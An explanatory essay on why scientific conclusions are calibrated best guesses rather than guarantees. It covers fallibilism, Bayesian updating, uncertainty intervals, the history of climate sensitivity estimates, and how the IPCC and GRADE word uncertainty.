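# Scientific Conclusions as Calibrated Best Guesses, and Why the Public Expects Guarantees

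## What it means to call a scientific conclusion a best guess

Calling a scientific conclusion a best guess means that it is the estimate the available evidence supports best. Researchers can state it precisely, attach a chance of being wrong to it, and revise it when new evidence comes in. A guarantee, by contrast, is a claim offered as having no chance of being wrong. *Making Sense of Uncertainty*, a guide that the British charity Sense About Science produced with working scientists, describes a radio interview in which the interviewer asks a researcher, "can you be certain?" The truthful answer is no, and the researcher then has to defend the findings against the suspicion that they mean nothing.

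A small conclusion shows the difference. Suppose researchers measure 400 adult Londoners, picked at random, and find an average height of 170 cm (the figures are invented). They could report this in two ways:

- The average height of adult Londoners is 170 cm, guaranteed.
- The average height of adult Londoners is about 170 cm, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 169 to 171 cm.

The guarantee rules out a true average of 170.4 cm, so if a much larger survey came out at 170.4, the guarantee would be wrong. The version with a range is a claim about the soundness of the method. If the researchers repeated the survey many times, with 400 new people and a new range each time, about 95 in every 100 of those ranges should contain the true average. A later result of 170.4 cm fits that claim well, while 175 cm would cast serious doubt on it.

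An uncertainty interval is a range of this kind, reported with how often such ranges should contain the true value. The 95% is easy to misread. Sense About Science describes the interval as the range in which the average would fall in at least 95 of 100 repeats, but a repeat average lands inside the original range only about 83% of the time, because the original average is also slightly off. A higher percentage requires a wider range, so at 99% the Londoners' interval would run from about 168.7 to 171.3 cm. The calculation covers only chance differences in who was sampled. If the tape measure reads 2 cm too long, every recorded height will be 2 cm too high, and the interval will be wrong even though it is narrow.

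### Why evidence cannot supply a guarantee

The researchers could come close to a guarantee by measuring every adult in London, which would leave only measurement error. But most scientific conclusions cover things nobody can measure in advance, such as the next patient, next year's rainfall, or every electron.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume set out the difficulty in 1739. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished people, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them. This inference seems to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and Hume asked what could justify that assumption. Pure reasoning cannot, because it establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and the course of nature could change tomorrow without contradiction. Experience cannot either, because arguing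 that nature will stay uniform since it has been uniform so far assumes what needs justifying. Hume knew of no other kind of argument. He accepted that people make such inferences and attributed them to custom or habit.

Two conclusions come out of this, one much stronger than the other. The strong one is that past observations give no justification at all for beliefs about the unobserved. Philosophers still argue over that. One reply that Henderson describes is that Hume left open a demonstration that the next loaf will very probably nourish, even though he ruled out a demonstration that it will. The weaker conclusion is that observations never make it impossible for the belief to be false. It needs only the point about contradiction, and it is enough to exclude guarantees. In *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2025) gets it almost from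 the definitions. He says that support that left no possibility of falsehood would be deductive rather than inductive.

Mathematicians prove theorems by deduction. In a valid proof, if the axioms are true then the theorem must be true, and no later observation can change that. Pythagoras's theorem and the germ theory of disease, which Sense About Science lists together as settled knowledge, are therefore settled in different ways. The theorem follows from Euclid's axioms, but physicists have to find out by measurement whether physical space obeys those axioms (according to general relativity, it does not quite do so near a massive body). Mathematicians do make mistakes, but those are errors in reasoning, whereas a scientist can reason correctly from good data and still reach a false conclusion.

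Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who founded pragmatism, reached a similar view through his work with instruments. He worked for the US Coast and Geodetic Survey for 32 years, partly on measuring gravity with pendulums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* traces his doubts about exact laws to that experience, where he saw that even careful measurements of the same length vary. He called his position fallibilism. In *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution*, he grants that the exactness of the laws of mechanics is "quite wonderful" but denies that any evidence could show it to be perfect, because an instrument cannot detect deviations below a certain size.

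Peirce admitted that the gap between extremely strong evidence and absolute certainty is small. He thought it mattered because someone who takes a theory to be absolutely exact will discard the facts that do not fit it. But he also thought the gap gave nobody the right to dismiss an observed phenomenon as a one-off irregularity, since that explains nothing. He still expected researchers who keep applying the scientific method to converge on the truth, though they cannot tell at any moment how far away they are.

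Karl Popper tried to describe science without any induction. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959), a scientist proposes a theory, deduces predictions from it, preferably ones that contradict the current theory, and compares them with experiment. If a prediction is false, so is the theory that entails it. If the prediction comes true, the scientist has merely found no reason to discard the theory, and a later test may still overthrow it. Popper calls a theory that keeps surviving severe tests "corroborated", but he says that anyone who decides a scientific statement needs no further testing "retires from the game". In practice, a failed test isn't final either, since a defender can always say that the experiment was unreliable, as Newton's defenders did against Einstein.

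This much agrees with Peirce. But Popper also denied that surviving tests makes a theory even probable, which is a problem for anyone who wants to attach probabilities to scientific conclusions. In a passage that appears in *Popper's Deductivism*, he quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that science reaches only degrees of probability, and objects that those probabilities would need their own justification, which brings back Hume's problem. This objection is hard to answer logically, but it is also hard to follow in practice. A patient deciding on an operation wants to know how likely she is to survive it. She can learn nothing about her own case from the tests the procedure has passed unless she treats past results as a guide, which is induction. Other fallibilists kept the probabilities. Rescher (1998), in *Fallibilism*, holds that scientists can assert a theory only as having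 some probability of being true.

### Knowing something that could be false

Philosophers also disagree about whether people can know something their evidence does not guarantee. Fallibilism, in today's usage, is the view that a person can know or rationally accept a claim even though it could turn out to be false. Infallibilism is the view that knowledge requires grounds that rule out every possibility of error. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism*, most epistemologists are fallibilists, and they tend not to be sceptics. That majority may be shrinking, though. Norton (2026), in *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem*, cites a 2018 book in which the philosopher Jessica Brown, herself a fallibilist, found infallibilism on the rise.

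David Lewis made the best-known plea for infallibilism in 1996. He asked readers to admit that the sentence "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possible sources of error" sounds wrong when heard afresh. On his account, a person knows something when her evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those she is properly ignoring, such as a demon making a cat invisible. One of Lewis's rules forbids ignoring whatever is actually the case, which ensures that only truths count as known. Norton replies that allowing this exception does not secure infallible knowledge, because people can find out what is actually the case only by fallible inference. He would instead count a well-supported claim as scientific knowledge whether or not it is true. Most epistemologists reject that because they think nobody can know a falsehood.

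For scientific conclusions, the dispute is largely about the word "know". Lewis gave conditions under which people may disregard the gap between evidence and certainty, but no way of collecting evidence that closes it. He may well have been right, though, that "she knows, but she could be wrong" sounds like a contradiction. If ordinary listeners hear it that way, a scientist who admits a chance of error will seem to them to be taking the claim back.

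### Credence and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. In *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology), Baruch Fischhoff notes that utility theory, the formal theory of choice, defines such probabilities by the gambles people would take. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow should be willing to pay up to 70 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains.

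Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days. If it rains on about 70 of them, she is well calibrated at that level. If it rains on only 50, she was overconfident. A single day can't show whether she is well calibrated, because she expected about 30 of the days to be dry. As Fischhoff points out, one event can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%, so a single surprise can refute a guarantee. Ranges can be tested the same way. If experts give ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, and more than 10% of the true values fall outside, the experts are overconfident.

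### "Could be wrong" and "is probably wrong"

The statistician David Spiegelhalter, a contributor to the Sense About Science guide, gives an example of how a doctor might speak to a patient: "of 100 people like you, 96 will survive the operation". A doctor who predicts that this patient will survive could be wrong, but the chance is only 4%, so the doctor is probably right. A listener who takes "could be wrong" to mean "is probably wrong" overestimates that chance as more than 50%. Rescher makes the same distinction for science in general, describing fallibilism as the view that scientific claims are tentative estimates but not necessarily false.

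People fall into this confusion more easily when they think about many conclusions at once. If 100 independent conclusions each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At least one is therefore probably false, even though each one is very probably true. Norton discusses a lottery puzzle with the same structure, in which each ticket will almost certainly lose but one is sure to win. Scientists have been wrong about some of their conclusions before, but that alone gives little reason to single out any particular conclusion as mistaken.

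One serious argument, which philosophers call the pessimistic meta-induction, goes from the claim that today's theories could be wrong to the claim that they probably are. In Howard's version, in *How to Talk about Science to the Public*, all past theories have turned out to be false or significantly limited in scope, so today's theories most likely will too. But a theory can be limited in scope and still give accurate estimates. Newton's law of gravity is incomplete, yet it is accurate enough to get a spacecraft to the moon and back. When a new theory replaces an old one, an estimate made with the old theory can still hold if the corrected value falls inside the stated range. The argument is therefore much stronger against claims that a theory is exactly and universally true than against estimates with honest ranges.

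### Possible error, probable error and disagreement

In public argument, people often confuse three claims: that a conclusion could logically be false, that it has a certain probability of being false, and that experts disagree about it. A conclusion that could logically be false can still be very unlikely to be false, and experts can agree that a conclusion is quite uncertain.

The climate researcher David Stainforth, also in the Sense About Science guide, imagines dropping a tennis ball. It might not fall, because a magician could have hidden magnets in the ball and the ceiling, but without any evidence of magnets, Stainforth would bet a lot that it will. Every claim about the world is open to that sort of doubt, so mentioning it adds no information about this one. Stainforth is less certain where the ball will come to rest. It may bounce off a chair or somebody's foot, so he can calculate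 only rough limits, but those limits are informative because they show how uncertain this particular prediction is. He thinks climate change is similar, with very little uncertainty about serious warming and a great deal about the details.

Disagreement among experts is different from uncertainty. In October 2005, with avian flu spreading, Fischhoff and colleagues asked a group of experts for the probability that the H5N1 virus would begin spreading efficiently between humans within three years. Most of the public health experts said around 10%, but a minority of them and the technology experts at the same meeting gave higher figures. Fischhoff suspects that the technology experts had noticed how worried the health experts were and inferred a high probability, when even a 10% chance of a disease expected to kill 15% of those infected is worrying enough. If everyone had answered 10%, they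 would have agreed and still been uncertain. Experts can also disagree while each is almost certain of being right. Howard complains that lobbyists present admissions of uncertainty as proof of a scientific controversy, a tactic that relies on the audience not noticing the difference.

### Why a best guess is not a mere guess

Howard describes science as a matter of "tentative hypotheses and best guesses". He objects to calling human-caused climate change "proven fact", although he thinks few scientific claims are as well established. The drawback of the word "guess" is that in ordinary speech it means an answer given without evidence.

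Researchers base their estimates on evidence, which limits what they can say. A person who has never seen a Londoner might guess an average height of 165 cm or 180 cm and have no reason to prefer either. The researchers with 400 measurements cannot say 180 cm unless they can explain what went wrong with their sample or their tape. The more evidence has accumulated, the more someone proposing a rival estimate has to explain. Howard's example is the conservation of energy, a principle in which scientists have gained confidence over a long time. Niels Bohr twice proposed theories that violated it, so physicists did not treat it as beyond question, but Bohr was willing to give it up only to solve a stubborn problem.

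Other people can also score the estimates once the outcomes are known. A full score rewards both calibration and resolution, which is how well the stated probabilities separate claims that prove true from those that prove false. Calibration alone is not enough, because someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but has no idea how any toss will land.

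Stating uncertainty requires knowledge. Forecasters who give a 20% chance of rain must understand the weather well enough to quantify their uncertainty, and Sense About Science argues that a detailed account of uncertainty should reassure people more than it worries them. Sometimes researchers cannot give such an account. Spiegelhalter mentions a patient with a completely novel condition, for whom the evidence is too limited to justify confidence in any number, so a doctor who gave a survival rate anyway would be guessing in the ordinary sense of the word.

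## How evidence adds up to an estimate with a stated uncertainty

A person's credence in a claim should change when new evidence comes in. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the size of the change. The arithmetic is simplest in odds. A credence of 10% is the same thing as odds of 1 to 9, since the claim is nine times as likely to be false as to be true. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

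*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the credence unchanged.

### From 10% to 97% in two studies

Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a new drug lowers blood pressure. They run a trial with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, and a 5% false-positive rate, meaning a 5% chance of seeming to detect it if it does not. The result is positive. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, so the odds that the drug works rise from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 16/25, or 64%.

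Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 100 are true and 900 are false. Trials find an effect for 80 of the true claims and 45 of the false ones, so 80 of the 125 positive results, or 64%, come from true claims. A claim with a positive result therefore has a 36% chance of being false, even though the false-positive rate is 5%, because few claims of this kind were true to begin with.

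If an independent team repeats the trial and also finds the effect, the odds rise by another factor of 16 to 256:9, a probability of about 97%. If a third trial then failed to find the effect, its likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, would lower the probability from 97% to 86%.

People who start from different credences end up closer together as trials accumulate:

| Starting credence | After one positive trial | After two | After three |
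|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 98% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 99.98% |

No number of positive trials takes any row to 100%, because each trial multiplies finite odds by a finite ratio. Someone who starts at exactly 0% or 100% stays there whatever the results. Statisticians call the advice to avoid those two values Cromwell's law. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) traces the name to Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". A person who treats a conclusion as a guarantee gives it a credence of 100%, so by Bayes' rule no later evidence could change their mind.

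### When the assumptions fail

The climb to 97% depends on two assumptions: that readers see all the results, and that the trials do not share a flaw.

Suppose a company runs five trials and publishes only the successful ones. A reader who sees one published success learns only that at least one of the five trials succeeded. The probability of that is 99.97% if the drug works and still about 23% (1 − 0.95^5) if it does not. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 16 to about 4.4, and the reader's credence that the drug works should be 33% instead of 64%.

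Now suppose both teams publish everything but use the same faulty blood pressure monitor. If the fault caused a false positive in the original trial, it may well cause one in the repeat. Suppose the chance of that is 50%, compared with 5% for an independent trial. The ratio for the repeat is then 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6, which raises the credence from 64% to only 74%. If the other team merely ran the same analysis on the original data, it was bound to get the same answer, and the credence should stay at 64%. Counting the studies that agree is useful only if we know how they could share an error. Researchers have directly measured how often published findings survive an independent repeat.

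### Pooling measurements

Many scientific conclusions are quantities, so researchers also need a way to combine numbers. Suppose one laboratory measures something as 2.0 with a standard error of 0.5, and another gets 3.0 with a standard error of 1.0. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The usual method weights each result by its inverse variance, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. This gives the more precise laboratory a weight of 1/0.25 = 4 and the other a weight of 1:

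*pooled estimate = (4 × 2.0 + 1 × 3.0) / (4 + 1) = 2.2*

*standard error = 1 / √(4 + 1) ≈ 0.45*

A weight of 4 for the precise laboratory's result makes sense because the other laboratory would need to average four independent measurements, each with a standard error of 1.0, to reach a standard error of 0.5. Bayes' rule gives the same pooled figures if the errors follow a bell curve and one result is used as the starting belief.

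The formula's standard error does not account for disagreement between the laboratories. If the less precise laboratory had got 7.0, the pooled estimate would be 3.0, still with a standard error of 0.45. But results of 2.0 and 7.0 are about 4.5 standard errors apart, which almost never happens by chance. Either somebody has made a mistake or the laboratories measured different things. Until they find out which, the stated range has to be wider than the formula gives, and may have to be wider than the range the more precise laboratory reported on its own.

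### Confidence intervals and credible intervals

For the original pair of results, the 95% confidence interval is 2.2 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.3 to 3.1. Like the interval for the Londoners' heights, it comes from a method that produces intervals containing the true value 95% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.3 and 3.1.

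A Bayesian credible interval does give that probability. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a prior, which is a spread of credences over the possible values, and then uses the data to update it by Bayes' rule. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the updated credence. If the prior treats all values as equally plausible, the credible interval here is also 1.3 to 3.1, which is probably one reason people confuse the two kinds of interval.

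Confidence intervals and credible intervals can differ when researchers know something beyond the data. Suppose a laboratory weighs a speck of dust on a scale with a standard error of 0.4 mg, and random error pushes the reading down to −0.9 mg. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.7 to −0.1 mg. Weights can't be negative, so the laboratory can tell that this is one of the 5 intervals in 100 that miss the true weight. Over many weighings, the method still produces intervals that contain the true weight 95% of the time. A prior that excludes negative weights and treats the rest as equally plausible gives a 95% credible interval from 0 to about 0.4 mg. This is more useful, but it depends on the prior, and another researcher could reasonably choose a different one.

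Both kinds of interval describe only statistical uncertainty, the chance variation in the data, unless researchers add an allowance for systematic error, such as the error from the overlong tape measure. If they suspect that both laboratories' instruments share an error of typically about 0.5, the total standard error becomes √(0.45² + 0.5²), or about 0.67, and the interval widens to between 0.9 and 3.5. Researchers can allow only for faults they have thought of, and past measurements suggest that they often allow too little.

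The model behind the calculation can also be wrong. Van der Bles and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin that someone has flipped and covered. The chance of heads is a half, assuming an ordinary coin and an ordinary flip. But a US penny spun on its edge reportedly lands heads only about 20% of the time, and a trickster's coin might have two heads. How far to trust the assumptions depends on what is known about the coin and its owner, and is hard to express as a number.

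In *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, Smith and Stern (2011) argue that researchers sometimes should not try to give a probability. They separate imprecision, where a researcher can give a probability reliable enough to act on, from ambiguity, where she cannot. An expert may have a credence, know that it is unreliable, and rationally refuse to bet on it. This is a difficulty for the theory that defines credences by the bets people would accept. Bayes' theorem shows how to update a probability, but not whether the probability was reliable enough to use. When a researcher cannot give a reliable probability, Smith and Stern suggest asking whether an outcome has less than, say, a 0.5% chance. An expert can often answer that without being able to give an exact figure.

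### Climate sensitivity from 1979 to 2021

Climate scientists have faced all of these difficulties in their long effort to estimate equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature after a doubling of carbon dioxide. According to Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate climate sensitivity*, the doubling alone would cause about 1 °C of warming. Feedbacks add to this. For example, melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Clouds are the hardest feedback to estimate.

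Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, give climate sensitivity as F/λ. F is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 4 watts per square metre, and λ is how much more energy the Earth sheds to space for each degree of warming. If λ is 1.3, the sensitivity is about 3.1 °C. It rises to 5 °C if λ is really 0.5 lower, but falls only to 2.2 °C if λ is 0.5 higher. Equal errors in λ therefore move the top of the range much further than the bottom, which helps explain why high values have been so hard to rule out.

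In 1979 the White House science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences how certain predictions of warming were. The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) records that nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. They had two early global climate models, which gave 2 °C and 4 °C of warming, according to Carbon Brief's *Why low-end ‘climate sensitivity’ can now be ruled out* (2020). The group considered how processes missing from the models might change the answer, kept the average of the two as its best guess, and allowed a wide margin of error. In the National Academies' *Predictions and Scenarios of Climate Changes*, a later Academy panel quoted the result as "near 3°C with a probable error of ± 1.5°C" and saw no need to revise it substantially.

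In older statistical usage, a probable error marks a range with a 50% chance of containing the true value. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, later adopted the same range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C but gave it at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. If Charney's group meant the term in the older sense, the IPCC was expressing more confidence in the same range.

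The IPCC raised the bottom of the range to 2 °C in 2007, and Common Dreams (2013), an American news site, gives the 2007 report's most likely value as 3 °C. Six years later the panel lowered the bottom to 1.5 °C again. The IPCC's 2013 *Summary for Policymakers* attributes the change to better understanding, a longer temperature record and new estimates of the heating from greenhouse gases and other causes. It gives no best estimate, because the different kinds of evidence did not agree. Sherwood and Forest write that estimates from the warming since the nineteenth century tended to be lower, while estimates from ancient climates and from models tended to be higher. The laboratories that measured 2.0 and 7.0 had the same problem. Climate scientists had more evidence than in 2007 but could not tell which part of it was misleading, so they were right to widen the range.

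Much of the conflict later turned out to involve clouds. The East Pacific warmed slowly, or even cooled, between 1980 and 2005, and the low clouds over it reflected more sunlight. Climate scientists call the influence of such regional differences the pattern effect. If the pattern is temporary, the warming so far understates future warming, so a low estimate based on it has a systematic error that better thermometers would not remove.

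In 2020 Sherwood and colleagues combined all the main lines of evidence by Bayes' rule, calculating how probable all this evidence would be under each possible value of climate sensitivity. They obtained a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C. In 2021 the IPCC adopted approximately this range, rounded to the nearest half degree. Its chapter *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* gives a best estimate of 3 °C, a 66% range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a 90% range of 2 to 5 °C.

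| Year | Assessment | Range (°C) | Width (°C) | Best estimate (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney's group | 1.5–4.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2–4.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5 | 3.0 | none |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5–4 | 1.5 | 3 |

The range narrowed mainly because separate lines of evidence all counted against the same extreme values. Suppose one line of evidence would lower the probability that sensitivity is below 2 °C from 50% to 10%, and an independent line would do the same on its own. Together they lower it to about 1.2%. The IPCC used four lines: the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming measured since the nineteenth century, ancient climates, and "emergent constraints", which are observable quantities that track sensitivity across climate models. The physics of feedbacks alone gave a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.7 °C, and ancient climates helped lower the upper end.

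The calculation also involved judgement. The evidence for the 66% range was partly missing or one-sided, so the IPCC placed each limit of that range about halfway between the best estimate and the corresponding 90% limit. It considered widening the combined range to allow for "unknown unknowns" but decided against it because it judged that the lines of evidence were unlikely to all be biased in the same direction. It had only medium confidence in the 5 °C upper limit.

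Scientists did not count climate models' own sensitivities as a separate line of evidence, because they had already used the models in all four lines and would have counted the same information twice. The models also share code, and sometimes whole components, so twenty models that agree are not twenty independent results. Their sensitivities had not converged despite decades of development, and the generation available in 2021 had a wider spread than the one before. This was partly because modellers had corrected known faults in how some clouds behaved, which raised the sensitivity of several models.

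### The disputes since 2021

Lewis reworked the 2020 assessment in 2022 with largely the same method and got a lower, narrower range. Sherwood and Forest reply that he did so mainly by rejecting a large pattern effect and by assuming that aerosols, fine pollution particles that reflect sunlight, had cooled the planet less than others think. Sherwood was defending his own work, but he and Forest also concede that the choice of prior matters. In the 2020 assessment, switching between two priors that each had supporters moved one end of the range as much as leaving out a line of evidence did.

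Sherwood and Forest complain more broadly that researchers in the studies that followed typically choose one plausible set of assumptions and calculate the uncertainty as if those assumptions were correct. Different teams have used essentially the same evidence and obtained ranges that barely overlap. Sherwood and Forest would average over all the assumptions that nobody can rule out, which gives a wider range. By that standard, they doubted in 2024 that anyone had significantly improved on the 2020 result.

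Estimates of climate sensitivity based on the last ice age can depend heavily on one assumption. The Substack writer justdean compares two such estimates in *Climate Sensitivity*. Hansen and colleagues estimated 4.8 °C, plus or minus 1.2 °C, in 2023. A year later, Cooper and colleagues estimated 2.1 to 4.1 °C after correcting the ice-age evidence for the pattern effect, which Hansen's team had not done.

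Since 2025 the debate has shifted to the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it sends back to space. In Stockholm University's *Earth's Energy Imbalance More Than Doubled in Recent Decades* (2025), the climate scientist Thorsten Mauritsen says its rapid rise "has taken us scientists by surprise". In 2023 the imbalance reached twice the IPCC's best estimate.

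Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, compared satellite data for 2001 to 2023 with climate models. The overall trend in the imbalance had no clear relation to a model's climate sensitivity, so they looked at its two parts separately. The satellites measured a strong rise in absorbed sunlight, partly offset by a strong rise in outgoing heat. Low-sensitivity models produced only weak rises in both, and every model with a sensitivity of 2.93 °C or below fell outside the satellite range. A summary with the same title from CICERO, the Norwegian institute where Myhre works, concludes that the lower half of the IPCC's sensitivity range is now less likely.

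A year later, Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026) took a different approach in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity*, looking at the average size of the imbalance between 2001 and 2025. In theory, a more sensitive planet sheds less extra heat as it warms and so should have a larger imbalance. They found this relation across most of the 30 models they tested, and the models that best matched the satellite measurements had sensitivities between 3 and 5 °C.

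Both results suggest a sensitivity above the middle of the IPCC's range, but there are reasons to discount them somewhat. Sherwood and Forest had warned that scientists already knew the imbalance well but lacked a reliable way to infer sensitivity from it, mainly because the amount of aerosol cooling is uncertain. Myhre and colleagues answer that the models' aerosol trend is close to the observed one, and would have to be too small by at least half before a sensitivity of 2.5 °C could fit. However, Bimpiri and colleagues cite evidence that aerosol cooling has declined faster than the models simulate. They also find that most models underestimate the rise in the imbalance, but think natural variability or wrongly specified heating explains this better than the models' sensitivity being too low.

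The two teams also used the same satellite record and the same generation of models, so an error in the record or the models could skew both results, as the shared monitor could in the drug trials. A sensitivity below 2.5 °C looks less likely than it did in 2021, but the drop in probability is smaller than it would be if the two studies were independent.

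## How uncertainty is worded, reported in the news and understood by readers

In 2021, the IPCC called 2.5 to 4 °C the "likely" range for climate sensitivity and 2 to 5 °C the "very likely" range. Both phrases are likelihood terms, which an assessment body ties to fixed ranges of probability. Readers who do not know those probabilities have to guess what the terms mean. Most people also learn of such findings from the news, after government delegates, press officers and journalists have had a chance to change the wording.

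### How the IPCC chooses its words

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) allows IPCC authors to describe how certain a finding is with a confidence level or a likelihood term.

Confidence levels run from very low to very high. To choose one, the authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, but no formula covers the combinations in between, and Mastrandrea and colleagues accept that the same combination could receive different confidence levels. They also warn against reading a confidence level as a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80% or any other figure.

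A likelihood term does stand for a probability:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can also use a few extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%. The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is "likely" as well as "very likely", and authors should pick the more precise term. They may use "about as likely as not" only for outcomes that they have some reason to put near 50%, not for those they know nothing about.

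A likelihood term needs a quantitative basis, such as a statistical analysis, a set of model runs or a formal survey of experts. Confidence in the finding should be high or very high, and authors can then omit the confidence level. If they know enough to give an exact probability range or a full distribution, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give it instead of the likelihood term.

### One finding, rewritten as the evidence improves

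Suppose a team is assessing how the heaviest storms in a river basin will change if the world warms by another degree (the example is invented). The rules lead to a different sentence at each stage of knowledge:

| What the team knows | How it could word the finding |
|---|---|
| Studies disagree even about the direction | Heavy rainfall could increase if sea winds strengthen, or decrease if storms shift north (limited evidence, low agreement) |
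| The direction, but not the size | Heavy rainfall will increase (medium confidence) |
| The rough size | Heavy rainfall will increase by something like 10%, as opposed to 1% or 100% (medium confidence) |
| A range | Heavy rainfall will increase by 5 to 15% (medium confidence) |
| A range and its probability | Heavy rainfall will likely increase by 5 to 15% |
| The full distribution | Heavy rainfall will increase by about 10%, with a 90% range of 1 to 19% |

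The word "likely" replaces "medium confidence" in the sentence because a likelihood term implies at least high confidence. A reader who does not know this convention could easily think the finding had become weaker.

The choice of term also depends on which claim the team decides to make. If its uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on 10%, with a 66% chance of an increase between 5 and 15%, then there is about a 97% chance of some increase and about a 17% chance of an increase above 15%. These three sentences all describe that one curve:

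- Heavy rainfall is extremely likely to increase.
- Heavy rainfall is likely to increase by 5 to 15%.
- Heavy rainfall is unlikely to increase by more than 15%.

A town planning flood defences might care most about the chance of more than 15%, even though it sounds the least worrying of the three. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to report such extremes because an improbable outcome can still do great damage.

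Committees make these judgements, and groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. One suggested remedy is for each author to write down an estimate before the discussion starts. The chapter should also include a "traceable account" of how its authors got from the studies to the rating. People react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, so Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider giving both figures. They also let authors state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming.

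### How medicine rates evidence

Medical reviewers have a simpler scale. GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations, has four levels of certainty. An international group of researchers began work on it in 2000, and its users include the World Health Organization and Cochrane, a network that reviews the evidence on medical treatments. The levels describe how far the true effect may be from the estimate:

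- **High:** reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate.
- **Moderate:** the true effect is probably close, but it could be substantially different.
- **Low:** the true effect may be substantially different.
- **Very low:** the true effect is probably substantially different.

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a workshop on assessment methods lists five reasons reviewers can then lower a rating: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large.

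If several randomised trials find that the blood pressure drug works, the certainty rating starts at high. If the reviewers learn that the company held back some unsuccessful trials, they might take off one level for publication bias. If everyone in the trials was under 50 and the question is about people over 70, they might take off another for indirectness, which would leave the rating at low. In 2020 Nancy Santesso and colleagues in the GRADE group proposed standard wording for each level. Reviewers write that the drug "reduces" blood pressure at high certainty, "probably reduces" it at moderate certainty and "may reduce" it at low certainty. At very low certainty, they write that the evidence is very uncertain.

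GRADE reviewers still have to judge whether a flaw is serious enough to lower the rating by a level. But they have to name the flaw, so anyone who disagrees knows which judgement to dispute. A reader who sees only "medium confidence" in an IPCC summary cannot tell whether it rests on a few studies that agreed or many that did not. But GRADE would be a poor fit for a question like climate sensitivity. Randomised trials are impossible there, so most of the evidence would start with a rating of "low", however well physicists understood it.

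### Problems with the IPCC scales

The 2010 rules were meant to make the IPCC's three working groups describe uncertainty in the same way. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, Working Group I, which covers physical science, had relied mainly on likelihood terms in the 2007 assessment. Working Group II, which covers the effects of climate change, had used both likelihood and confidence terms. Working Group III, which covers ways of cutting emissions, had rated only evidence and agreement.

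In 2007 the IPCC attached numbers to its confidence levels, so "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's work and recommended against assigning probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The IPCC responded by removing the numbers from the confidence scale.

The reviewers had a point, since a claim such as "some farmers will suffer" is almost certain to come true, and giving it an 80% probability tells readers little. But the change made confidence levels much harder to check. Nobody can now say how many "high confidence" findings should be right, so their calibration can't be measured.

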